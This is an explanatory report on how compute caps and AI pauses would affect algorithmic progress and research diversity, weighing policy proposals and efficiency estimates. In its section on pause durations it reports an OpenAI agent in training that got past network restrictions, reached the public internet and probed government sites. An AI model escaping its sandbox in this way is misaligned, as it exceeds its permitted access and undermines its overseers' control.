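# How Compute Limits and AI Pauses Affect Algorithmic Progress and Research Diversity

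## What is claimed for compute limits, and the terms needed to test it

A compute limit is any rule or commitment that restricts how much computing power an actor, such as a company or a state, may own or use to develop artificial intelligence. A pause is a temporary halt to training or developing AI models above some level of capability or computing power. People propose these measures mostly for safety, to gain time to learn how to control powerful systems before stronger ones arrive. But a limit would also change the conditions for research across the field, and there is little agreement about what would happen to AI research if governments or companies restricted access to the largest computing resources.

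In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support the development of tools for "pacing the frontier". *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses the phrase to mean moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction build AIs above a specified level of capability. In November, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) made a more concrete proposal, under which companies would disclose how they divide their computing power and cap the share used to make models more capable. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay by a year an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI systems at an accelerating pace. This estimate concerns speed and leaves open who would be doing research during that year, and on what.

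### Compute and algorithmic progress

Compute is computing power used for AI. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) distinguishes two ways of measuring it. The first is total operations, counted in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on real numbers, such as a multiplication. The second is hardware capacity, the number of operations per second that the available chips can perform. A limit can target either measure. One chip running for ten days does as many operations as ten chips running for one day, but a single chip can't be used to test a method for making ten chips work together.

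Developers divide their compute among several uses. Training compute is used to produce a finished model. Experiment compute is used to test ideas, including the many that fail, before or alongside the final training run. The rest serves customers, screens for misuse or sits idle. Most compute spending at AI labs goes to experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), a newsletter essay from a research group that collects data on AI trends. A limit on the size of single training runs could therefore leave most experiments unaffected, whereas a limit on a company's total stock of chips would constrain both training and experiments.

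Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets developers reach the same result with less compute. The term is loose, because much of the measured improvement may come from better training data, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out. Effective compute is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Suppose a lab trains a model with 10^24 FLOP, and researchers then find a method twice as efficient. The next run of 10^24 FLOP achieves what would have taken 2 × 10^24 FLOP with the old method, so the lab's effective compute has doubled without any new chips.

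Suppose a rule halves the lab's compute budget. With the new method, the lab can still match its old model. How long it would wait for such a method depends on how fast efficiency improves. The best guess in the same Epoch AI article is about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. At tenfold a year, efficiency doubles every three to four months; at twofold, it takes a full year. This is why *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that regulators would have to keep lowering any threshold on training compute. But these times assume that discovery continues at the same rate after the cut, and that new methods work as well on small budgets as on large ones. Much of the dispute over compute limits is about these two assumptions.

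The second assumption fails for some methods. A scale-independent innovation gives about the same proportional gain at every compute budget, while a scale-dependent innovation gives a larger advantage over its predecessor as compute grows. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025), which uses the terms "compute-independent" and "compute-dependent", puts the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in the scale-dependent group. At very small sizes, an older design, the LSTM, can be more efficient than the transformer.

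### What a limit would restrict in December 2026

Both parts of effective compute are rising quickly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that training compute has been growing about fivefold a year. It puts the cost of the largest training runs at about $500 million in computing resources alone and projects $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation. OpenAI's published pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text before later training, has been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025, according to Cotra and Denain in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). Loss is only a partial gauge because it does not account for reinforcement learning (training by reward for successful outputs), as Kaplan notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). AI systems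 also now do a good deal of the research. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) estimates that AI labour has sped up research about twofold so far, without compute having become the bottleneck.

### What supporters expect

Supporters often make three claims together about what a compute limit would do, but each could be true even if the other two are false.

A compute limit could let more people take part in AI research. If nobody may train at the largest scale, a university group with a few dozen chips works closer to the leading edge, and its results count for more. *Green AI* (2019) argued that rewarding efficiency would make the field more inclusive, and *Scaling Down the Scaling Laws* (2026) makes a similar case for experiments designed around small budgets, which require less hardware and money from newcomers. Neither paper quite argues for a limit, because both recommend adding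 small-scale research to large-scale research. *Green AI* presents its approach as an option, "not an exclusive mandate". A limit would take large-scale research away, which may not have the same effect. It is also unclear whether compute is what keeps people out. When the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University surveyed more than 400 AI researchers, more of them named talent than compute as what limited their choice of projects.

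Compute limits could lead researchers to put more effort into efficiency. Economists use the term "induced innovation" for invention steered by the price or scarcity of an input. Epoch AI sees some of this already in labs with little compute, which have reason to try risky algorithmic ideas that might save a lot of it. Labs with far larger training runs lose far more when such an idea fails. In another report, CSET expected slower growth in compute to send researchers towards efficiency and towards methods built for specific applications. It offered AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, as a possible early example. CSET also thought efficiency gains were unlikely to make up fully for the lost growth in compute, so overall progress could slow even if researchers put more effort into efficiency.

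Compute limits could change which methods lead on benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. *Single Headed Attention RNN* (2019) contains an early form of this idea. It argues that if research concentrates on large models, only large models will benefit from its improvements, and small ones may come to look like a dead end because they were neglected. Sanderson and colleagues found some experimental support for this in tests on small language models, where scale-independent techniques gave a combined gain equivalent to as much as 3.5 times the compute, while scale-dependent techniques made the smaller models worse.

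So rankings can flip with size, but that doesn't mean they would flip under any limit that a government might adopt. In one set of experiments that Epoch AI discusses, the transformer was already 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP, a billionth of the budget in the example above. Only an extremely tight cap would make the LSTM competitive again. A flip is more plausible for methods that help mainly at larger scales, such as mixture-of-experts, a design that activates only part of the network for each piece of text. Sanderson and colleagues say its benefits are greatest in very large models, such as those trained with more than 10^23 FLOP.

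### What critics expect

Compute limits could slow discovery. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) stresses that researchers need compute to find out whether an idea works, and more to find out whether it still works at scale. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) raises the possibility that the field may recognise a new paradigm only after someone has run it at sufficient scale. In that case, a limit would keep researchers from noticing the alternatives that its supporters hope to see.

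The size of the slowdown is hard to estimate. Barnett catalogued 36 innovations in pretraining and estimated that researchers could have developed about half of them even under a cap equal to the training compute of GPT-2, a model from 2019. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. But losing the other half doesn't sound like a small loss, and a simple count gives a minor adjustment the same weight as the transformer. Despite the twofold speed-up, Davidson still thinks progress might be much slower if developers could not keep increasing training compute. The companies probably hold the best evidence. When the independent evaluator METR studied how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in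 October 2026* (2026).

Incumbents could benefit most from greater compute efficiency, so an efficiency drive can fully succeed without narrowing their lead. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, distinguish an access effect, where more actors can afford a given level of performance, from a performance effect, where the same spending buys more performance. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. That opened the task to almost anyone, but the same kind of improvement also let the largest investors get further ahead.

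But their simple model holds each actor's spending constant, which a limit would change. A ceiling that binds only the leaders would shrink their advantage in compute, while a freeze on everyone's holdings would preserve it. *Cruxes for overhang*, a forum post on the after-effects of compute restrictions, treats the loss of the leaders' head start as a drawback of capping training compute, because it leaves more labs in close competition. Even without that head start, the established firms might keep their customers and economies of scale. Only some designs for a limit, then, seem to protect incumbents.

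A limit could also create an overhang, meaning unused compute or algorithmic progress that could produce a rapid jump once the limit ends. *Cruxes for overhang* sets out two simplified models. In one, progress resumes at its old rate, so a one-year pause leaves capabilities permanently one year behind. In the other, progress has an underlying curve, and labs catch up with it as soon as they are allowed to. The post places the truth somewhere between the two models but does not say where. It adds that overhang matters only if the limit ends suddenly or somebody evades it.

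If chips kept accumulating fast enough to sustain fivefold annual growth through a two-year pause, the first training run afterwards could be roughly 25 times as large as the last one before it. That estimate is probably too high, since companies would buy fewer chips if they could not use them, but *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) includes the same mechanism in a formal model in which compute grows while the lab waits. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a summary of the philosopher's views, warns that a moratorium could also leave many actors just below the threshold, ready to race when it ends. Some of those actors would be the newcomers whom supporters count as a benefit.

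### Compared with what?

All of these claims compare what happens under a compute limit with what would happen without one, and only one of those outcomes can be observed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that efficiency would have improved tenfold in a year without a limit but improves fivefold under one. The limit has left methods half as efficient as they would have been, but someone who only compares January with December sees a fivefold gain and wrongly credits scarcity for it.

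Claims about participation also need a baseline, because access may widen without a limit. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) argues that models built on small budgets could converge on the performance of the best ones under present scaling. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) thought that rising costs might produce an oligopoly at the frontier even while capabilities spread. An analyst who starts from the first forecast will attribute much less of any increase in participation to a limit than one who starts from the second. Steady growth in compute is not a safe baseline either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that companies may sharply reduce their spending if the investments fail to earn revenue, and progress would then depend more heavily on algorithms even with no limit in force.

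Past data only partly fill the gap. Barnett's catalogue covers a period when the leading labs had relatively plentiful compute, and Barnett states that it does not model how researchers would adapt to scarcity. They would probably run smaller experiments, abandon failures sooner and look for different things, which would make the true loss smaller than the estimate. But the published papers also leave out failed experiments and much of the later testing at scale, which would make the true loss larger. It isn't clear which error is larger.

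### Participation and research diversity

Participation is the number and kind of people who take part in research. Research diversity is the spread of topics and methods they pursue. A thousand new groups that all adapt the same freely available model would raise participation but might lower diversity. Twenty rich laboratories working on twenty unrelated designs would make a diverse field with few participants.

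The causes differ as well. *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020) predicts that commercial involvement will narrow the field because firms want to reuse a technology across many markets and favour what they can easily deploy. Closing the compute divide, the gap in compute between large AI companies and other researchers, would not remove that incentive. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026), summarising work by Varoquaux and colleagues, likewise lists distorted research priorities and concentrated decision-making power as separate harms of the race to scale.

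More work on efficiency does not guarantee wider participation either. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) reports that 72% of the machine-learning papers in its sample valued efficiency, but only 14% of those valued needing few resources. Efficiency more often meant that a method could handle larger models or more data on the same hardware, which is most useful to those with the most hardware.

### The steps of the estimate

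The order of work matters, because later answers depend on earlier ones. Nobody can say which methods a limit favours, for instance, without knowing how low it sits. For a given limit, an analyst would:

1. specify which compute the limit covers, whose, and for how long;
2. measure algorithmic progress and how much of it depends on scale;
3. estimate how much the cut in compute slows algorithmic research;
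4. consult economic history on what inventors do when an input becomes scarce;
5. predict which methods gain and which lead on benchmarks;
6. judge whether more people could take part;
7. measure the diversity of research topics;
8. check the predictions against US export controls on chips for China;
9. work out what happens when the limit ends.

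## Specifying the limit: which compute, whose, and for how long

A ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP and a ban on owning more than five AI chips are both compute limits. The first would barely affect a typical university laboratory, while the second could force it to give up most of its equipment. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* points out that people have argued far more about whether to slow AI down than about how. Before estimating any effect, an analyst needs to know what the limit caps, whom it applies to, how low it is, how long it lasts and whether it also restricts research into algorithms.

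### What the limit counts

The simplest limits cap the number of operations in a single training run. A company under such a limit may own any number of chips and run any number of experiments, as long as each run stays below the cap.

Barnett defines two broader limits. A FLOP cap gives each actor a budget of operations that resets at intervals, for example 10^21 FLOP a month. A hardware cap limits the combined speed of the chips that an actor may own and use. His example is 5,000 TFLOP/s (5 × 10^15 operations per second), which would allow five of Nvidia's H100 chips, which many proposals use as a unit of measurement.

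Five H100s running at full speed would use up that monthly budget in a little over two days, so the hardware cap is much looser than the FLOP cap for anyone content to run a few chips all month. The hardware cap is stricter for work that needs many chips at once. ZeRO, one of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue, spreads the training of a large model over many chips. Testing it took a negligible number of operations but about 50,000 TFLOP/s of hardware, ten times what the hardware cap allows, so it would have been legal only under the FLOP cap. The original transformer experiments would have fitted under either cap.

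Larsen and Dean propose a cap on the compute used to make AI more capable. Companies would log the hours each chip runs, convert different chips to a common unit and sort the work by purpose. In the proposal's example, capabilities research falls from 64% of compute to 19%, while serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. Safeguards against misuse and research with little effect on capabilities each rise from 4% to 11%.

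Larsen and Dean's definition of capabilities research includes experiments to improve algorithms and data, as well as work that benefits both safety and capabilities. Their cap would therefore give a company a strong reason to find more efficient methods but leave it much less compute for finding them.

The cap also rises with the company's total compute. If that total grew 3.4-fold, 19% of the new total would equal 64% of the old one. Each chip a company buys to serve customers therefore increases its research allowance, which favours companies that already have many customers.

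Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap, somewhat tighter than the 19% in the example, would delay an intelligence explosion by one year. They say this would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use the year to set up a more durable policy. They published quickly and say they are not very confident in any given detail, so the one-year figure is a rough guess for that one cap.

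Lifland and colleagues suggest minimum shares of compute instead, such as 70% for serving customers and 25% for safety research, which would leave at most 5% for everything else. Companies would have to publish nearly all code and outputs from the safety research, so outsiders could see work done on hardware they can't afford. Requiring companies to use all their compute to serve customers would amount to a full pause.

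A limit could apply to capability instead of compute. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, which would require a measure of capability such as pretraining loss.

### Whom it binds

A university group might have 24 H100s in three servers, while a company has 100,000. If a cap of five H100s applied to everyone, the company would lose its hardware advantage, but the university group would lose 19 of its 24 chips. If the cap applied only to leading companies, the group would keep all 24.

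Both versions narrow the gap, but only the second leaves the university's own research intact. The choice between them depends partly on why compute matters to a small group. Even a universal cap might help a group that struggles because larger rivals get to every result first, but it makes things worse for a group whose experiments are already too small to show whether an idea works.

A universal cap on the share of compute used for capabilities research would be even odder. The university has no customers to serve, so a 15% cap would let it use fewer than four of its chips for that research, and it would have to find another use for the rest. Larsen and Dean include an appendix on limiting their scheme to frontier companies, meaning those with the most advanced models.

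The broadest proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett also works. It sets out a treaty led by the United States and China that would eventually cover as many countries as possible. Superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The treaty would forbid clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would also apply to organisations much smaller than the big companies. The draft lists three eight-chip H100 servers in one building, the same equipment the university has, as an example of a cluster that would need monitoring.

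A limit can also apply to a single country. Scher and colleagues think a pause by the United States alone might last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Lifland and colleagues are more hopeful, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to learn from and worse American algorithms to steal. Both could be right if Chinese companies reached the American level quickly and then slowed down because they had no leader to copy.

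### How low it sits

Scher and colleagues propose several thresholds:

- Above 10^24 FLOP, the treaty would ban training.
- Above 10^23 FLOP, it would ban further training of an existing model.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers would need approval and monitoring, and could use only methods on an official list.
- Below 10^22 FLOP, they could train without approval or monitoring.

These limits are low by current standards. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the ceiling. But the limits are looser than Barnett's example of 10^21 FLOP a month, under which a laboratory would need 83 years to accumulate enough compute for one run of 10^24 FLOP.

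The level also helps determine which organisations a limit constrains in practice. The university's 24 chips would need about 16 months at full speed to reach 10^24 FLOP, so a ceiling there would apply to everyone but mostly affect organisations with far more hardware. Even 16 H100s could reach the approval threshold of 10^22 FLOP in about a week, so a university that wanted to try an unlisted method without approval would have to keep its runs shorter than that.

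### How long it lasts

Most proposed limits have never been in force, but OpenAI paused some of its own work twice in 2026. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, August 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for deployment. The company paused after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and early evidence that a forthcoming model might have dangerous hacking abilities. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when the paper was published. OpenAI continued smaller-scale training and evaluations, and it gave priority to safety research as it moved work into more secure systems.

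The August changes also required extra compute after the pause ended. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used roughly 20% as much compute as the model activity it monitored.

The second pause was wider. On 20 September, an agent in training got past OpenAI's network restrictions and reached the public internet. OpenAI stopped that run and later halted all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (IANS, 2026). Training resumed on 1 October, and *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (Radar Digital, 2026) puts the pause at 11 days. The full halt may have been shorter, because *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) places the decision within hours of a company disclosure on 25 September.

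Researchers can wait out pauses this short, so they have little reason to change what they work on. A year is long enough to redirect a team, and a decade would influence the subjects students choose and the hardware that companies build. Scher and colleagues expect their treaty might have to last for decades and doubt that five years would be enough.

The condition for ending a limit also matters. OpenAI said in September that it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", as Condon reported. Two days later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting their restrictions after, among other things, researchers have spent years building a record of solving problems in AI alignment, the work of making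 AI systems behave as intended. Conditions like these give a company that wants to resume training a reason to pay for safety research. With a fixed end date, the company lacks that reason and may simply prepare for the day the limit ends.

### Whether research itself is restricted

Most compute limits leave people free to look for better algorithms with the compute they still have. Scher and colleagues would restrict that search too, although they describe restricting research as "normally a bad idea". They assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. To keep the same control over capabilities, regulators would then have to lower the proposed 16-chip threshold to a single chip in about two and a half years, or in about 14 months if efficiency improved tenfold a year. As the threshold kept falling, they would eventually have to monitor home computers.

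They also worry about sudden advances. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of progress at once, and they think an approach other than deep learning might need far less compute. Their treaty would therefore prohibit research that leads to more capable general AI, with exceptions for narrower uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology. They list new model designs, training algorithms and ways of selecting data among the methods that produce frontier models, but leave out techniques that do not change a trained model, such as better prompting.

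This treaty would ban much of the efficiency research that supporters of compute limits hope for. People who predict that a compute limit will lead to a burst of efficient new algorithms are assuming a different kind of limit.

Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* discusses the opposite arrangement, a proposed deal between the United States and China that would pause software progress from about 2030 while total compute kept growing, roughly 100-fold by 2033. Lifland and colleagues also suggest a rule with no cap on compute, under which companies could automate their research and development only with models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier.

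The kind of work a limit encourages depends on what remains legal. Of the limits below, only the temporary halt has been tried, so the last column contains predictions based on incentives.

| Kind of limit | What stays legal | What it therefore rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on each training run | Any number of smaller runs, on any number of chips | Getting more from a run of fixed size, especially for companies that can afford many trials |
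| Budget of operations per month (Barnett) | Short bursts on any amount of hardware | Cheap experiments, and engineering tests that need many chips briefly |
| Ceiling on hardware (Barnett) | Running the permitted chips without a break | Long experiments on few chips, and methods that need little memory |
| Cap on the share for capabilities research (Larsen and Dean) | Growth in total compute, serving customers, safety research | Winning customers, and learning more from each experiment |
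| Temporary halt on the most capable models (OpenAI) | Work on smaller or less capable models | Whatever would end the halt, such as better security |
| Ceiling on runs plus restrictions on research (Scher and colleagues) | Existing models, approved methods below the ceiling, narrow applications | New uses for known methods |

### Carrying evidence from one limit to another

People often mistakenly apply evidence about one kind of limit to another. Barnett found that about half of the innovations he studied would have fitted under a tight cap, which sounds reassuring about compute limits in general. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* sounds more alarming. It models an AI company that loses nine-tenths of its compute for experiments, automated researchers and final training runs alike, and finds that progress becomes about six times slower, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8.

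The two results are compatible. Barnett compared each cap with the compute behind one published innovation at a time, so the comparison cannot show how many such projects a company could run under the same cap. The model reduces a company's total research budget. It also compares that company with one whose compute is frozen, so the gap would presumably be larger if the other company kept buying chips.

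Barnett therefore does not show that a 15% cap on capabilities research is harmless. It would also be wrong to say that a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP per run makes progress six times slower, since companies could keep all their chips and continue experimenting below the ceiling. Even the 15% cap fits the model poorly, because it is roughly a fourfold cut from the 64% in Larsen and Dean's example, and the company's total compute could keep growing.

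OpenAI's pauses are easy to misuse in the same way. They lasted days or weeks and applied to one company, while its rival Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI did report "great cost and delays to frontier research", but attributed them to meeting new security standards. A compute cap over the same two weeks, with no other changes to the company's systems, would have affected it differently.

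Evidence from one compute limit applies best to another when both make the same resource scarce for the same people. US export controls on chips come close to a hardware cap on one country, but researchers there can still learn from foreign rivals with plentiful compute. Under a worldwide cap, they would have no such rivals.

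## Measuring algorithmic progress and how much of it depends on scale

Scher and colleagues assume that efficiency improves threefold a year, which would give regulators two and a half years to lower the treaty's threshold from 16 chips to one. If efficiency improved 1.6-fold a year, regulators would have almost six years. Researchers have published estimates close to both rates, and the estimates differ partly because of whether training budgets were growing while the methods improved.

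### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers express the value of a new algorithm as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which compute would have to rise for the old algorithm to match it. They usually give a single number, but in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) treat the gain as a function of the compute budget, f(C). If the old algorithm reaches some level of performance with compute C, the new one reaches it with C/f(C). For a scale-dependent innovation, f(C) grows with C. At small budgets it can be below 1, which means the new algorithm needs more compute than the old one.

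An invented example shows how this works. As compute rises, pretraining loss tends to fall along a power law towards a floor that no model can get below, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Suppose two algorithms have these losses above the floor:

- old algorithm: (C/10^18)^−0.10
- new algorithm: (C/10^18)^−0.15

The two loss curves cross at 10^18 FLOP, where both losses equal 1. The old algorithm reaches a loss of 0.50 with 10^21 FLOP, and the new one reaches it with 10^20, a tenfold gain. Setting the two losses equal and solving for the gain gives f(C) = (C/10^18)^(1/3), where C is the old algorithm's compute. The gain is therefore 100-fold at 10^24 FLOP but one-tenth at 10^15, meaning the new algorithm needs ten times as much compute as the old one there.

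A laboratory limited to runs of 10^17 FLOP would correctly reject the new algorithm for runs of that size. For a laboratory working above 10^18 FLOP, with a compute budget growing fivefold a year, the gain from the new algorithm would grow by the cube root of five, or about 1.7-fold a year. Anyone tracking that laboratory's efficiency against the old algorithm would record steady algorithmic progress, even though nobody had invented anything since the first year. If a rule then froze the compute budget, the recorded progress would stop.

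### Estimates from published models

The standard estimate comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, a 2024 paper by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a formula in which loss depends on the number of parameters (the values a model adjusts as it learns), the amount of training data and the calendar year. The year accounts for improvement that size and data don't explain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports their finding that the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. People usually round this to a threefold gain per year. Gundlach and colleagues give the total gain as about 22,000-fold.

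The formula makes efficiency depend only on the date. It assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods in any given year, and that a method improves efficiency by the same factor on a small compute budget as on a large one.

Several newer estimates are higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on one capability scale by combining their scores on 38 benchmarks. Their main method gives about sixfold a year, according to a list compiled by Epoch AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 16-fold to 60-fold a year for models from 2023 to 2025. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes a 2025 guess of about fourfold by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Anson Ho, the lead author of the 2024 paper, gives a personal best guess of tenfold in Epoch AI's newsletter. His guess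 includes the training stages after pretraining, which the 2024 estimate leaves out.

MIRI's figure is for catch-up progress, the fall in compute needed to match a capability that somebody has already reached. Part of any such fall can come from distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger "teacher" model. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities for about 3% of the training compute. The usual accounting excludes the compute used to train the teacher. Under a worldwide cap, developers could still distill large models that already existed, but nobody could train a larger teacher.

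Estimates of algorithmic progress also depend greatly on the choice of performance target. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, found that the compute needed to train an image classifier to 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months. For 88% accuracy, it halved every 0.67 months, which, taken literally, would be a more than 200,000-fold reduction per year. Scale-dependent innovation would produce faster progress on harder targets. But such estimates often rest on a handful of models, as Epoch AI warns, so some of the difference is probably noise.

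### Testing the innovations one at a time

Gundlach and colleagues, most of them at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, took a more direct approach. They started with a modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They then swapped its components for alternatives, mostly older ones, one at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. The modern choices gave these gains:

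- 1.87-fold for changing where the network normalises its internal signals;
- 1.67-fold for AdamW, a method of adjusting the parameters during training, over the older SGD;
- 1.44-fold for rotary encoding, a way of representing word order;
- 1.17-fold for SwiGLU, a function applied inside each layer;
- less than 1.05-fold for changing the schedule that sets the size of each training step.

Multiplying the efficiency gains from separate papers tends to overstate algorithmic progress. When Gundlach and colleagues compared the modern transformer directly with the LSTM, they found it 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains, including the step from the LSTM to an early transformer, predicts 21.7 times. Four changes made to the transformer since 2017 improved efficiency 1.33-fold together, where multiplication predicts 3.55-fold. The researchers suggest that components work best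 with the parts they were designed for.

The team then included published estimates for three improvements it had not tested: twofold for mixture-of-experts, threefold for better data and about 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into units. This brought the total to about 76-fold, still 290 times smaller than 22,000-fold.

To look for the rest, they trained transformers and LSTMs in a range of sizes, adjusting the learning rate for each size, and fitted a power law to each family. The transformer's loss fell with an exponent of 0.093 and the LSTM's with 0.067, so the curves diverge as they do in the invented example. The 7.9-fold saving in the earlier test was for a total loss of 5.3, which is 3.4 above the floor of about 1.9. For the harder target of 2.5 above the floor, the transformer needed 29 times less compute than the LSTM. Its advantage roughly doubles with every tenfold increase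 in compute, and the team extrapolates it to 77-fold at the compute budgets of 2017, when the transformer appeared.

Most of the other changes had little effect on the slope. A transformer with the four newer components removed had an exponent of 0.089, so its curve was almost parallel to the modern transformer's. The choice between AdamW and SGD also made little difference.

The second scale-dependent innovation is a rule for dividing a compute budget between model size and training data. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens (words and word fragments) in the training data, so developers with a fixed budget have to choose between a larger model and more data. A 2020 recipe by Kaplan and colleagues implies that a developer with ten times the compute should train a model about 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as much data. Hoffmann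 and colleagues found in 2022 that both should grow by the same factor, about 3.2, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling after one of their models. The two recipes perform similarly over part of the range that Kaplan's team tested, but at larger budgets the older one produces models that are too big for their data. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from switching recipes using published formulas, assuming that developers followed the first recipe and then the second.

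For a budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, typical of notable models in 2023, they reconstruct the total gain since the LSTM as follows:

- 352-fold from replacing the LSTM with the transformer;
- 3.7-fold from rebalancing model size against data;
- 2.6-fold from everything else they included, of which mixture-of-experts accounts for a factor of two.

These gains multiply to about 3,360. Their logarithms add, so each gain's share of the total is its logarithm divided by ln(3,360). The two scale-dependent innovations together account for ln(352 × 3.7) / ln(3,360) = 7.17/8.12, or 88%.

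That share may be too low for the innovations it covers. The calculation treats mixture-of-experts as a fixed twofold gain, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites one study that estimates a sevenfold gain at 10^22 FLOP and another that estimates a 20-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP. In both studies, the gain keeps rising with compute. Even without these larger estimates, counting the original twofold gain as scale-dependent would raise the share to 97%.

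The first version of the paper extrapolated to 2025 and arrived at a larger total, more than 20,000-fold. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* summarises that version, and Epoch AI and Forethought both discuss it.

### What a fixed budget removes

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress at a budget of 10^16 FLOP could have been only about 20-fold, compared with 3,360-fold at 2023 budgets. Over eleven years, that averages 1.3-fold a year instead of 2.1-fold. Researchers had the same inventions in both cases. The difference comes from using them with more compute, so holding compute fixed removes gains that people usually credit to ideas.

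A compute cap would preserve the algorithmic gains already available below it. A company limited to 10^24 FLOP per run would keep the transformer's full advantage at that scale and lose only the further advantage that larger runs would have brought.

Whether that loss matters depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers trained on increasingly large compute budgets. The series improves by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but not at all relative to ordinary transformers, over which they assume a constant twofold advantage. Nobody trying to overcome the cap would use an LSTM, so a regulator needs to know how much better today's methods will become at the capped budget.

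The best direct evidence on this comes from small models. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, entrants try to train a 124-million-parameter model to a fixed loss on fixed data as quickly as possible. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach) estimates from the contest's records that the FLOP needed fell about 1.6-fold a year between 2019 and 2026. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained combinations of model recipes and data collections from each year between 2019 and 2025, using at most 10^19 FLOP per run. They measured a combined improvement from recipes and data of 1.57-fold a year.

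Some small-scale estimates are higher. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, say that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 from 2019 to 2026. That is about 2.5-fold a year, for a target that modern laboratories would consider trivial. Gundlach gets about 2.2-fold a year from the speedrun after adding a rough allowance for better data. At 2.5-fold a year, the step from 16 chips to one would take three years, not much longer than Scher and colleagues expect.

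Forethought concludes that a hard cap on training runs would work better than earlier estimates implied, which weakens the case for also banning research into algorithms. That follows if researchers under a cap would make the same kinds of discoveries as before, but they might not. Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers may have found so many scale-dependent methods because compute was growing. If compute stayed limited, they would have more reason to look for methods that make better use of small runs.

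Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, improving this kind of algorithm doesn't increase capability until compute grows, so a cap on compute would eventually stop progress. If researchers could switch to another kind of algorithm, progress would continue. We can't tell which is closer to the truth from the historical rate of progress at small compute budgets, because researchers put most of their effort into larger ones.

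### How much weight the result can bear

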